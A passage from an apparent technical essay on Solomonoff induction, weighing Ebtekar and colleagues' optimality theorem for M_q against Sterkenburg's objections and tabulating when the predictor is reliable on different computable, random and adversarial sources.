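Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that M_q is not a practical algorithm and treat it as an optimum for unlimited computation. Any program used in its place has a rival, computable in about the same time, that beats it by an unlimited amount on some sequence. The theorem therefore limits how much any predictor can beat M_q, but not how much one can beat the program someone actually runs. Sterkenburg's complaint that the ideal gives no guidance on which approximation to choose still stands.

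The argument also depends on an assumption about how predictors are designed. The theorem defines information through M itself, so on its own it implies only that a rival can't beat M_q by much more than M_q would gain from reading the rival's code. To conclude that real rivals contain little information, Ebtekar and colleagues assume that designing a predictor is a computable process that may use randomness. They derive this from the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that all physical processes are computable. Sterkenburg found the same thesis hard to evaluate as a justification for reliability.

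If the thesis holds for all of nature, physical sources are computable, so the thesis implies reliability as well. Even then, the two guarantees can differ greatly in strength. A source may take billions of bits to describe, which makes the bound on M's errors very weak. A rival's advantage depends only on knowledge of the data that its designers have and M_q lacks, which may be very little.

The bound also holds only for log loss. On the sequence that makes every guess by M_q wrong, one of the two constant guessers makes at most half as many mistakes, though that guesser's code contains almost no information about the sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that a bound for other losses might also have to count information about the halting problem, but they leave this open.

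### Which guarantee survives each kind of source?

Solomonoff's predictor M is optimal in log loss relative to computable predictors on every sequence, but it is reliable only on some. How far its optimality justifies relying on it depends on how well the best computable predictor does.

| Source | Do M's forecasts approach the source's probabilities? | Loss of the best computable rivals |
|---|---|---|
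| Doubling blocks | yes | none |
| Coin of unknown bias | yes | close to that of the true coin |
| Runs that end when M is confident and the share of 1s has swung | no | at most of order log² n in total |
| Biases of 1/4 and 3/4 set by a random sequence | no | about 1 bit per symbol |
| Always the symbol M considers less likely | no | about 1 bit per symbol |

Doing about as well as the best rivals is very useful on the attacker's runs, where those rivals predict almost every symbol correctly. On the last two sources, it is no more useful than always forecasting 1/2.

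How much this matters depends on what the forecasts are for. Someone who must forecast every symbol and is scored only by log loss has good reason to want M, because it never does much worse than a simple computable alternative and they needn't assume anything about the source. But someone who can decline to act may need to know whether a confident forecast is safe.

Suppose an engineer will switch on a machine only if forecasts above 0.9 eventually stop failing. If the sequence of doubling blocks has a weight of 2^(−100), M can give the true symbol a probability below 0.1 at most 30 times, so the failures stop. On the attacker's runs, M makes such an error at every turn, and there are infinitely many turns. Switching to a computable predictor would not help, because if it guessed every symbol correctly from some point on, the sequence would be computable and M's failures would stop too.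 The engineer therefore has to assume something about the source, even though M is optimal.
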